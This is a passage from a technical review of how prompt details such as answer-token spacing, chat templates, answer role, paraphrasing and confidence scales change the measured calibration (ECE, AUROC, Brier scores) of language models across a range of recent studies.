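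Including a space in the answer token can also reverse conclusions about the rest of the layout. Brackets, numbers and a space before each label all lowered ECE when the answer token had no space but raised it when the token included one. For example, numbers gave a lower ECE than letters when the token had no space (1.94 against 2.58), but a higher one when it did (1.94 against 0.50).

Putting the options before the question produced the highest ECE, but it also cut accuracy by 16 to 17 points. Average confidence in the spaced letters must have fallen by at least 12.7 points, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The higher ECE therefore comes from a large drop in accuracy, with confidence falling by less than accuracy, rather than from a change in confidence alone.

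Shuffling the options changed ECE much less. Across the original order and five random ones, ECE was between 2.51 and 3.32 without the space and between 0.41 and 0.64 with it. ECE can stay stable even when individual answers change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that models changed their answers under reordering mainly when the two most probable letters had similar probabilities. The gap between those two letters in the original order predicted whether the answers in the other orders would disagree, with a median AUROC of 0.82. The prediction was much weaker when the original answer was wrong (AUROC 0.63).

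Option order can matter more on a small test whose options follow a fixed scale. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reassigned the letters in 60 medical prompts in all 23 possible ways. Model accuracies ranged from 55% to 82% in the original order and from about 70% to 76% after shuffling. The test measured only accuracy, but a change that large would also change ECE unless confidence changed with it.

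### Possible explanations

These experiments show that the choice of token changes calibration, but not why. The most common suggestion is that the effect depends on how often each token sequence appears in training text. A tokeniser that merges spaces with letters rarely produces a separate space followed by "D", so the model has had little training on that sequence. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense favour this kind of explanation. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *How tokenization influences prompting* also suggests that the effect of splitting a token depends on which usage was more common in training. Neither source counts how often each token follows "Answer:" in a training set.

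Llama 3.1's tokeniser never merges a space with the digit after it, so a separate space after a colon would often come before a digit. This might disturb the model's predictions about letters, though that is conjecture. The few-shot result also complicates the frequency explanation. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a few examples do not remove it, since ECE for "D" fell only from 2.58 to 2.24 when five examples in the prompt showed the model the separate space followed by a letter.

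The results count against the idea that the answer token should match the label in the option list. In Llama 3.1, the embedding of "D" (the list of numbers that represents the token) has a similarity of 1.0 with the "D" in the list and about 0.3 with a different bare letter. For spaced letters, the figures are about 0.6 and 0.2, so the matching label is harder to tell apart from the others. Spaced letters still gave better accuracy and calibration. When Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense put a space before each label in the list so that it matched " D", ECE for " D" rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.74.

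### Longer stems, brackets and other answer formats

A longer delimiter can improve calibration by making an option letter more likely to come next. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of starting the assistant's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" instead of leaving it empty. The share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid option rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. The model's adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE with bins that adapt to the data, fell from 0.206 to 0.129. The error fell for all four models on all four datasets in the calibration test.

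Part of that improvement may come from better answers, because the model's MMLU accuracy also rose, from 63.1% to 68.4%. The empty reply often left the format probability low, so it is a much worse starting point than a prompt that already ends in "Answer:".

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* keeps each answer fixed to separate the effect of the delimiter from changes in accuracy. It uses free-text answers from five instruction-tuned models on four datasets. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the assistant's, which also put a space before the answer, changed the ECE of token confidence by 0.031 on average. Changing the instruction text around the question had a much larger effect, 0.175.

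Brackets can cause a more serious error when the program scores a token that the model is very unlikely to produce. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found this error in lm-polygraph, a library for estimating uncertainty. Its default P(True) prompt offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", but the library reads the raw probability of "True" at the start of the reply. On 500 questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the most probable token for three Qwen3 models was almost always one of the bracketed labels. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005.

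The resulting confidence was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.47. Either comparing "(A" with "(B" at the same position or normalising "True" against "False" raised it to 0.86. On MMLU, the two corrections reached only 0.56 and 0.66 respectively, because the models often began by answering the multiple-choice question quoted in the prompt. These figures measure discrimination, so they don't show how well calibrated the corrected confidences are.

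The evidence on boxed answers is only indirect. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) prompts models to put the answer to a mathematics problem after "####" and extracts it with a pattern-matching program. DeepSeek-R1-8B, whose developers trained it to put final answers in a box, scored below its published results. The paper suggests that this mismatch is the main reason, but it doesn't report a comparison in which only the delimiter changes.

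Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the single character that separates solved examples in the prompt and found that accuracy on MMLU could vary by up to 23% in either direction. They could make any of the models they tested rank first by choosing the character. They did not measure calibration.

### Should researchers score the space with the letter?

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense recommend scoring the space and the letter together and ranking models only on that basis. The advice is sound for a prompt that ends in "Answer:" with lettered options, because it matches how the tokeniser splits the complete text and it raised accuracy in every model on MMLU. The lower ECE is a weaker reason, because a researcher who picks whichever token gives the lowest ECE will make models look better calibrated than they are. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the recommended token gives a higher ECE,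 which is still the figure to report.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues ran the closest independent check, scoring answer letters with and without a leading space on 240 reading passages. Three Qwen3 models chose the same option under both scorings in 96% to 98% of cases. This agreement is consistent with the Qwen models' modest changes in accuracy on MMLU, but the check does not test whether ECE falls.

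Their other experiments show why the advice doesn't always apply. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a rating from 1 to 5 and added a space before each number, the total probability of the options' first tokens rose from almost zero to 0.99. But all five options then began with the same token, the space, so their first-token scores were identical. With Phi-3, some numerical options had different first tokens only when the prompt ended in a space, the opposite of what is recommended for letters.

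A safer rule is to tokenise the complete string, including the template and the answer, and score the first token at which the options differ. After "Answer:", this token is usually the space and letter together. After an assistant marker that ends in a line break, it may be the letter alone, and in a JSON field it may include the opening quotation mark. Two studies can follow this rule and still score different tokens, so a reported ECE is reproducible only if the paper gives the exact end of the prompt and the scored token.

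## Chat templates and the role that gives the answer

Two prompts can end in the same characters and have the same scored token but differ in all the earlier text, including the role markers of a chat template. If the prompt already contains an answer, the markers also attribute it to the assistant or the user. Both the markers and the attribution can affect calibration.

Researchers often give base models plain text and instruction-tuned models a chat template, so a difference in ECE between them could come from the tuning, the template or both.

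### Separating the template from the training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They gave six base models and their tuned versions the same plain-text MMLU prompt, and also gave the tuned models the questions in a chat template. The table gives the ECE of token confidence in all three tests, with the changes calculated before rounding.

| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template | Change from tuning | Change from template |
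|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | +0.051 | +0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | +0.022 | +0.029 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | +0.197 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | +0.074 | +0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | +0.322 | +0.038 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | +0.120 | +0.023 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | +0.131 | +0.027 |

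Tuning added 13.1 percentage points to ECE on average, and the chat template added another 2.74. Accuracy also rose by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template, so lower accuracy can't explain the higher ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main source of miscalibration and that the template aggravates it.

This conclusion fits the Qwen and Gemma models better than the Llama ones. Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for about two fifths of the total tuning effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the template added almost as much to ECE as tuning did, and in Llama 3.1 70B it added slightly more.

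The prompts also differed in their wording. The plain-text prompt began "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the template version included an instruction to answer the question. An effect of 0.027 could come from the new instruction instead of the role markers, since changing the instruction text had a much larger effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

### The size and scoring of the test

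Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not state how many MMLU questions they used, but they appear to have used a small sample of 285, which would be five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Of the 18 accuracies they report, 15 match a whole multiple of 1/285 to two decimal places, which an arbitrary percentage would do only about 3% of the time. The other three, all from tuned Gemma 3 models, do not match, so 285 is an inference.

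If it is right, the template gives each Llama and Qwen model between one and nine more correct answers. With 285 answers spread over most of the ten bins, chance alone would also give a perfectly calibrated model a top-answer ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.05. Most of the base models are close to this range, so their scores are compatible with near-perfect calibration but can't show which base model is best calibrated.

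Chance is unlikely to explain the large tuning effects in the Gemma models and Qwen3 4B. The template effects are much smaller, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. ECE rose in all six models, which makes a small average effect credible, but the changes in individual models are uncertain.

There is also some doubt about which ECE the paper reports for this test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as all-options ECE, but the Brier scores of Gemma 3 4B are too high for that. With the template, the model had an accuracy of 58.1% and a Brier score of 0.416. The probabilities of four options can't add up to more than 1, so the squared error averaged over the options is at most 0.5 when the model chooses wrongly and 0.25 when it chooses correctly. The highest possible Brier score is therefore

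$$0.419 \times 0.5 + 0.581 \times 0.25 = 0.355.$$

The reported score is possible if it covers only the chosen answer. A model that was almost certain of every choice and wrong 41.9% of the time would have a top-answer Brier score and ECE of about 0.42, which matches the reported 0.416 and 0.421. The scores for the other models in this test probably also cover only the chosen answer. If so, and if the confidences are raw, the Qwen3 30B base model's ECE implies an average format probability of at least 0.77, instead of the 0.84 that all-options ECE would imply.

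The 2025 study of the space before the answer letter, by two of the same researchers, used a similar template on the full MMLU test. It found much lower ECEs, about 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B Instruct. When the 2025 study scores the space together with the letter, the two studies' accuracies for these models differ by less than half a point. The difference in ECE must therefore come mainly from the confidences or from how the two papers calculated ECE.

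### An earlier test in a conversation format

He et al. ran their main 2023 experiments on tuned models in plain text, then repeated the MMLU tests in a conversation format to see whether it made a difference. They used the FastChat program to turn each question into an exchange between a person and an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero et al. are therefore not quite right that all earlier work had evaluated tuned models only in the chat format.

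With five solved examples in the prompt, the conversation format made little difference to accuracy or ECE. With no examples, the result depended on the answer delimiter. The tuned models were underconfident when they had to produce a letter straight after "Answer:" and overconfident when the prompt supplied an opening bracket.

Format probability is a likely reason for this difference, because He and colleagues used raw confidence and found that the models' preferred response formats changed considerably in a conversation. A chat model often begins with a word like "Sure" instead of an answer letter.

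Adding examples improved calibration with both delimiters, but only to the level of the plain-text prompts. The larger tuned models did not always follow the examples' response format. He et al. took the results as further evidence that tuning had distorted the models' answer probabilities.

Both studies therefore suggest that the template is not the main reason for overconfidence in tuned models. The 2023 study found almost no effect with five examples, while the 2026 study found a small increase in ECE without examples. The studies also used different models and ways of reading confidence, so it is unclear whether a few examples would remove the template's effect in newer models.

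### The template's effect on other readouts

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their three-way test with P(True) and with verbalised confidence, given either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases. In the template version, the option the model had to judge was in the assistant's message.

They measured verbalised confidence by calculating the probability of each possible response, from 0% to 100% or from "very low" to "very high", rather than letting the models write freely. To correct for models' tendency to favour short labels, they subtracted each response's log-probability in a prompt without the question, then took the response with the highest score. This confidence can differ from the one a user would see in a chat.

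Here are the changes in ECE when they added the template to the tuned models:

| Model | Token confidence | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.049 | −0.047 | −0.136 | +0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.029 | +0.039 | +0.200 | +0.136 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.002 | −0.013 | +0.069 | +0.042 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.024 | −0.041 | +0.092 | +0.111 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.038 | +0.077 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
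| Gemma 3 27B | +0.023 | +0.078 | +0.131 | −0.070 |
| Average | +0.027 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.048 |

The template lowered the ECE of P(True) in three of the six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the ECE of token confidence by 0.049 but lowered that of P(True) by almost the same amount. The average changes in ECE are all positive, but they are weak predictors of the template's effect on a particular model and readout.

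Tuning had a more consistent effect. On the same plain-text prompts, the tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model in all 18 comparisons with these three readouts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' conclusion about tuning is therefore better supported than their conclusion about the template.

### The same answer in the assistant's or the user's message

Where the answer appears in the template may matter as much as the template itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by comparing two prompts. For the planet question, the first would put "Answer: B" in the assistant's message and ask for a confidence in the next user message. The second would put the question, "Answer: B" and the confidence request in a single user message.

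They again tried all four options for each MMLU question. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's message in all six models and with all three readouts. The average increase was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. ECE was also higher in every case, and 15 of the 18 differences were significant. The differences ranged from 0.002, for Qwen3 4B with P(True), to 0.436, for Qwen3 30B with phrases.

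They then ran the role test on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA, and MMLU without the list of options. They also tested a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on MMLU. The table shows how much higher ECE was when the answer was in the assistant's message. Every row except the last is an average over the six open-weight models.

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
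| MMLU with options | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| MMLU without options | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| GSM8K | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

The difference was in the same direction for every model, task and readout, although it was sometimes close to zero. With the percentage readout on GSM8K, for example, it was 0.003 for Qwen3 30B and 0.241 for Llama 3.1 8B. The three ECE differences for GPT-5.2 were significant, but its Brier score was significantly worse only with phrases.

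The role test also changes the interpretation of the template results. These are the average ECEs on MMLU for the six pairs of open-weight models:

| Prompt | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Tuned model, template, assistant's answer | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, template, user's answer | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

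Compared with plain text, the template raises average ECE on all three readouts when the answer is in the assistant's message and lowers it when the answer is in the user's. A researcher could therefore report that chat templates harm or improve calibration, depending on which message contains the answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer to the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. This does not always restore the base model's calibration. With P(True), the tuned models' average ECE remains about twice that of the base models. With phrases, the tuned models' average ECE is lower than the base models', but the base models are poorly calibrated on that readout.

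### Lower confidence or better judgement?

Much of the improvement comes from lower confidence overall. Only one of the four options is correct, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's message, depending on the readout, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's. When confidences are this high, almost any reduction lowers ECE.

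With percentages and phrases, the average difference in ECE was nearly the same as the average difference in confidence (0.179 and 0.181 for percentages, 0.261 and 0.268 for phrases). Subtracting a constant from every confidence could have had a similar effect on ECE without making the model any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With P(True), Qwen3 4B's confidence was 0.164 lower for answers in the user's message, but its ECE was almost unchanged, so lower confidence does not guarantee better calibration.

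Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the confidences for correct and incorrect answers from all the models together and generally saw no clear separation between the two. However, one group of incorrect answers had confidences of up to 60% in the assistant's message and near zero in the user's, so moving those answers to the user's message corrected a serious error.

The Brier scores suggest a larger improvement in discrimination for some models. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the Brier score over four options could not be lower than 0.1875, the score for giving every option 0.25. With phrases, Qwen3 4B scored 0.476 for answers in the assistant's message and 0.060 for answers in the user's message. Lowering every confidence by the average difference of 0.416 would have reduced the score only to about 0.20, so the model must also have separated right from wrong answers much better.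 This result is surprisingly strong for a small model, but the paper does not report AUROC, which would test it directly.

### Ownership bias and other explanations

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the higher confidence in the assistant's answers "ownership bias". They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own message as evidence that it was confident in that answer, since otherwise it would have given a different one. They also argue that the result is evidence that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, is not the dominant influence, because sycophancy should raise confidence in the user's answers.

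The experiment shows that these two prompts produce different confidences. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ownership, because the prompts differ in more than the role. According to the paper's appendix, the version with the assistant's answer asks for a percentage or phrase describing the model's confidence that "your answer" is correct, while the version with the user's answer asks about "the answer". The opening instructions also differ, and the version with the assistant's answer puts the confidence question in a separate message.

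The word "your" could affect confidence on its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares questions about how a model itself would behave with the same questions about a generic agent. On six evaluations where a high score indicated harmful behaviour, naming the model lowered the predicted score by 0.15. On a capability test, where a high score is favourable, naming the model raised the predicted score. These were predictions of behaviour rather than confidence in an answer, but a similar favourable shift would raise confidence in "your answer". To isolate the effect of the role, a researcher would need to keep the wording and the number of messages the same.

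Another limitation is that the models did not generate the answers in the MMLU role test. The researchers inserted all four options into the assistant's message, including at least three that the model would not have chosen. The test therefore measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model, which may differ from the effect of the model producing it. The paper describes the assistant's GSM8K answers as self-generated, so this limitation may not apply to that task.

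In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, when a model had answered a question incorrectly, its stated confidence in its own wrong answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. The prompt did not identify who had written either answer. A model can therefore favour its own answers because of their content, without any role marker. This effect is much smaller than the average differences in the role test, although the models and questions were not the same.

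Evidence from other tasks suggests that attribution also matters. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models were more likely to stick to an earlier answer when they could see it, if the answer was their own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another language model, this bias disappeared: the model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant. This supports the idea of ownership, but the outcome was whether the model changed its answer, not a calibration score.

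Models may also have learned that assistants rarely doubt what they have just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. The paper calls this failure a "blind spot" and measured it at 64.5% on average. Forcing the model to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%. The paper links the problem to a lack of self-correction in the training data. The same habit could raise confidence in the assistant's answers even if the model doesn't judge whether they are its own, but the role test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

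The case against sycophancy is also limited, because the user's message presents the answer as part of a multiple-choice question and doesn't say that the user believes it. *AssertBench* (2025) tests what happens when the user explicitly calls a statement correct or incorrect. Calibration error was lowest when the user called the statement correct and highest when the user called it incorrect, a difference of about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 68 for o3-mini. Both models are old, but the results suggest that moving an answer to the user's message could replace one bias with another if the message also includes the user's opinion.

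The role that gives the answer affects comparisons between standard methods, even though the effect has no settled explanation. In a chat, the guess in Tian and colleagues' two-stage method would normally be in the assistant's message. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) prompt is closer to putting the answer in the user's message. If one study uses the two-stage method and another uses P(True), part of the difference in ECE may come from the role that gives the answer instead of the readout.

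## System prompts, paraphrases and the wording of the confidence question

Even after researchers fix the template, role and answer delimiter, they still have to write the instructions around the question. They can ask a model to "answer the question" or to "provide an answer to the question", and they can tell it to be cautious or to act as an expert. These choices can change the model's confidence even though the correct answer stays the same.

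P(True) and verbalised confidence depend on the wording of both the task prompt, which asks for the answer, and the confidence question, which asks how likely that answer is to be right. Token confidence depends only on the task prompt. If researchers ask for the confidence in a separate step, rewording the confidence question can't change accuracy. Rewording the task prompt can change the answer, its accuracy and the confidence.

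Early studies varied the confidence question to get better-calibrated numbers. Tian and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage prompts, prompts that asked for several guesses, and prompts that asked for phrases instead of numbers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues also varied their prompts in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). More recent studies measure how much confidence changes when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning.

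### Rewording the task and rewording the confidence question

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten versions of the instruction to answer and seven versions of the confidence question on four sets of open-ended factual questions. Three of the confidence questions asked for a "probability" on different scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10), and two replaced that word with "confidence" or "certainty". The other two offered 13 phrases from Tian and colleagues' work, ranging from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain".

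They scored robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidences in the same answer under different prompts, so a score of 1 means the wording has no effect. For verbalised confidence, robustness was 0.986 when they reworded the task prompt and 0.913 when they reworded the confidence question. The average standard deviations were therefore 0.014 and 0.087, a sixfold difference. They suggest that the model usually gives the same answer when the task prompt changes, so the request for confidence that follows is nearly identical each time.

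The comparison probably understates the effect of the task prompt. The robustness score leaves out prompts that led the model to a different answer, which were 12% of the prompts on TriviaQA and 36% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The score for the confidence question also includes some variation that comes from converting answers to numbers, not from the model. For example, "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that gives that answer to one wording and "100%" to another appears to have changed its confidence by 0.05.

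Averages also hide large jumps in confidence on individual questions. In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters correctly answered "the anode" under all ten task prompts, but its P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. In another, a Mistral model's verbalised confidence in a single answer split between 1.00 and 0.00 in the same way.

Across the four datasets, verbalised confidence was more robust to the task prompt (0.98 to 0.99) than P(True) was (0.93 to 0.95). This is less of an advantage than it seems, because the robustness comes partly from the models giving almost the same number whatever they have answered. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues also measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The gap was only 0.03 to 0.08 for verbalised confidence, compared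 with 0.18 to 0.28 for P(True).

### Paraphrases, irrelevant tokens and system messages

If a model's answers depend on the exact wording of a question, samples from one wording may agree and still be wrong. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to improve uncertainty estimates. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, generated paraphrases of each question, and sampled answers from GPT-3.5 and from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They measured uncertainty as the spread of the answers' meanings, calculated by representing each answer as a list of numbers.

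The experiment kept the total number of answers fixed and varied how many paraphrases those answers came from. The table shows the AUROC for 12 answers per question.

| Model | Dataset | One wording, 12 answers | Six wordings, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
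| Llama 2 chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Adding an answer to a new paraphrase raised AUROC more than adding another answer to the same wording. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six paraphrases gave an AUROC of 0.849, slightly higher than 12 answers to a single wording. The chat model gained four to five points from paraphrasing, while the base model gained almost nothing. Cox and colleagues conclude that further training had made the chat model more dependent on exact wording. The results fit that explanation, but they come from only one pair of models, which are now old.

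Cox and colleagues call these AUROC figures "calibration", but AUROC only measures ranking. A model can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly overconfident. Their uncertainty measure isn't a probability, so it would have to be converted to one before computing an ECE. The table therefore shows that paraphrasing helps to identify wrong answers, but not whether it would improve ECE.

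They also compared paraphrasing GPT-3.5's prompt with adding irrelevant tokens to the question and with using different system messages. For each method, they sampled one answer from each of six variants and compared the result with six answers to a single randomly chosen paraphrase. All three methods improved AUROC, paraphrasing the most, without lowering accuracy. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values.

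Disagreement between answers under different system messages is a useful sign of error. Because the system-message experiment pools six messages, it can't show whether any one of them makes a model better or worse calibrated.

### Prompt styles

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz De Araujo and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompt styles on 12 models and four datasets. Few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, worked best for methods that train a separate model to predict whether an answer is right. That finding concerns the separate model's confidence, so it is not a reason to prefer few-shot prompts for token or verbalised confidence.

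Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 instruction-tuned language models whether one variable directly causes another, using pairs of variables from six published causal graphs in fields such as medicine and public health. Each prompt asked for a yes or no and a confidence from 0 to 100. The simplest prompt style gave only the subject area and the variables' names. The others added definitions, a request for brief reasoning (chain of thought), five solved examples, or both examples and reasoning.

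No prompting style gave the best calibration across models and datasets. Chain of thought lowered the ECE of verbalised confidence for Gemma 4 E4B on three of the six graphs, but AUROC did not consistently improve. The model's confidence moved closer to its overall accuracy without becoming a better guide to which answers were right. Combining examples with reasoning produced the highest rate of confident false claims of direct causation. The styles are not pure rewordings because they provide different amounts of information, and some of their effect on ECE may come from changes in accuracy.

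Kumar and colleagues also used the disagreement between styles as a measure of confidence. They took the majority answer over the five prompts and counted the share of prompts that agreed with it. These are the averages for the five largest models:

| Confidence | Squared-gap ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between prompts | 0.016 | 0.772 |
| Verbalised | 0.205 | 0.448 |
| Token, normalised over "yes" and "no" | 0.217 | 0.582 |

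This ECE squares the gap in each bin, so it is not comparable with most other ECE figures. A squared-gap ECE of 0.205 corresponds to an ordinary ECE of between 0.205 and 0.453 (the square root of 0.205), depending on how the gaps vary between bins. The AUROC of verbalised confidence was below 0.5, so the models tended to state higher confidence in their wrong answers than in their correct ones.

Agreement between prompts looks much better on both measures, as the paraphrasing results suggest, but with only six graphs, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement also needs five responses per question, and it applies to the majority answer, which can differ from the answer to any single prompt.

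### How ECE can improve without new information

A prompt can lower ECE just by lowering every confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 45 right of the 60 answers it is more confident in, and 22 right of the other 40. A researcher then adds an instruction to be cautious, which lowers every confidence by 0.20 but doesn't change the answers.

| | Default prompt | Cautious prompt |
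|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first 60 answers | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the other 40 answers | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The cautious prompt cuts ECE by five sixths, but AUROC stays at 0.61 because the order of the confidences has not changed. Subtracting 0.20 from every confidence under the default prompt would have achieved the same result. The Brier score also improves because it includes calibration error, so neither it nor ECE reveals that the confidences contain no new information.

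The improvement also depends on how hard the questions are. On an easier test where the model was right on 95% of the first group and 85% of the second, the default prompt would have an ECE of zero and the cautious prompt an ECE of 0.20.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured ECEs of 0.16 to 0.27 for the verbalised confidence of four models. It then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with a value fitted to observed accuracy and never reverses the order of two confidences. This reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032 without a new prompt. Most of the original error therefore came from the numbers attached to the confidence levels.

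A personality instruction can have a similar effect. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) studied models that judged the relevance of search results while adopting different personalities. A more cautious personality lowered confidence even in correct judgments, but overconfidence fell by more, so the paper's overall calibration score improved. That score isn't ECE, and the improvement doesn't show that the models became better at recognising their own mistakes.

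AUROC can also be high when confidence doesn't distinguish between right and wrong answers to the same question. In a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance of answering that question correctly. The AUROC was 0.83 and the ECE 0.01, even though the confidence didn't depend on the answer given. Such a confidence would help in deciding which questions to pass to an expert, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question.

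### Confidence scales

Most confidence questions ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use very little of that scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models tested on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

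They then changed only the upper limit of the scale and divided each response by that limit, so that 19 out of 20 became 0.95. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. The table gives the average ECE over the three datasets.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
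| 0–10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0–50 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0–100 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE for every model, 0.02 to 0.04 below the standard scale. But this advantage depends heavily on the choice of bins. Dai and Wang recalculated ECE for two models on MMLU, using bins with equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. The advantage of the 0–20 scale shrank from 0.028 to 0.003 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.033 to 0.003 for Llama 4 Maverick. When most answers share two or three confidence values, a small change in those values can move many answers into another bin.

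There is better evidence that the 0–20 scale improves discrimination. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score that adjusts for task difficulty and equals 1 when confidence captures all the available information. The average score rose from 0.76 with the 0–100 scale to 0.82 with the 0–20 scale, and each model improved significantly. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the improvement on MMLU persisted when Dai and Wang sampled responses more randomly.

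These results need replication. The paper reports an accuracy of only 78% for GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, which is surprisingly low for school mathematics, and gives the model's ECE on MMLU with the 0–100 scale as 0.07 in one place and 0.082 in another.

Raising the lower limit of the scale made calibration worse. With a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 0.17 to 0.24 for Qwen3 30B. Dai and Wang found that the models' responses clustered even more tightly near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

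By contrast, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) generally favoured the standard 0–100 scale over 0–1 in prompts for models that evaluate other models' responses. It did not test a 0–20 scale, and it measured calibration with the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. Its prompts included a sample response, which was 30 in a prompt that asked how confident the model was and 50 in one that asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A difference in results between those two prompts could come from the wording or from the sample number.

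The evidence shows that two studies can both report "verbalised confidence" and get different ECEs because one asked for a number from 0 to 20 and the other for a number from 0 to 100. It does not establish a single best scale.

### Personas and system prompts

There is little evidence on how system prompts affect ECE. Most relevant experiments put a persona or instruction somewhere in the prompt, and many measure something other than ECE.

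Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster on MMLU. With confidence given on a 0–100 scale, their measure of discrimination changed only from 0.94 to 0.93. In a separate test, they reversed the labels so that the lowest number meant certainty, and the measure fell to 0.91. They did not report ECE for either change. The forecaster persona could have lowered every confidence rating, and with it ECE, while barely affecting discrimination.

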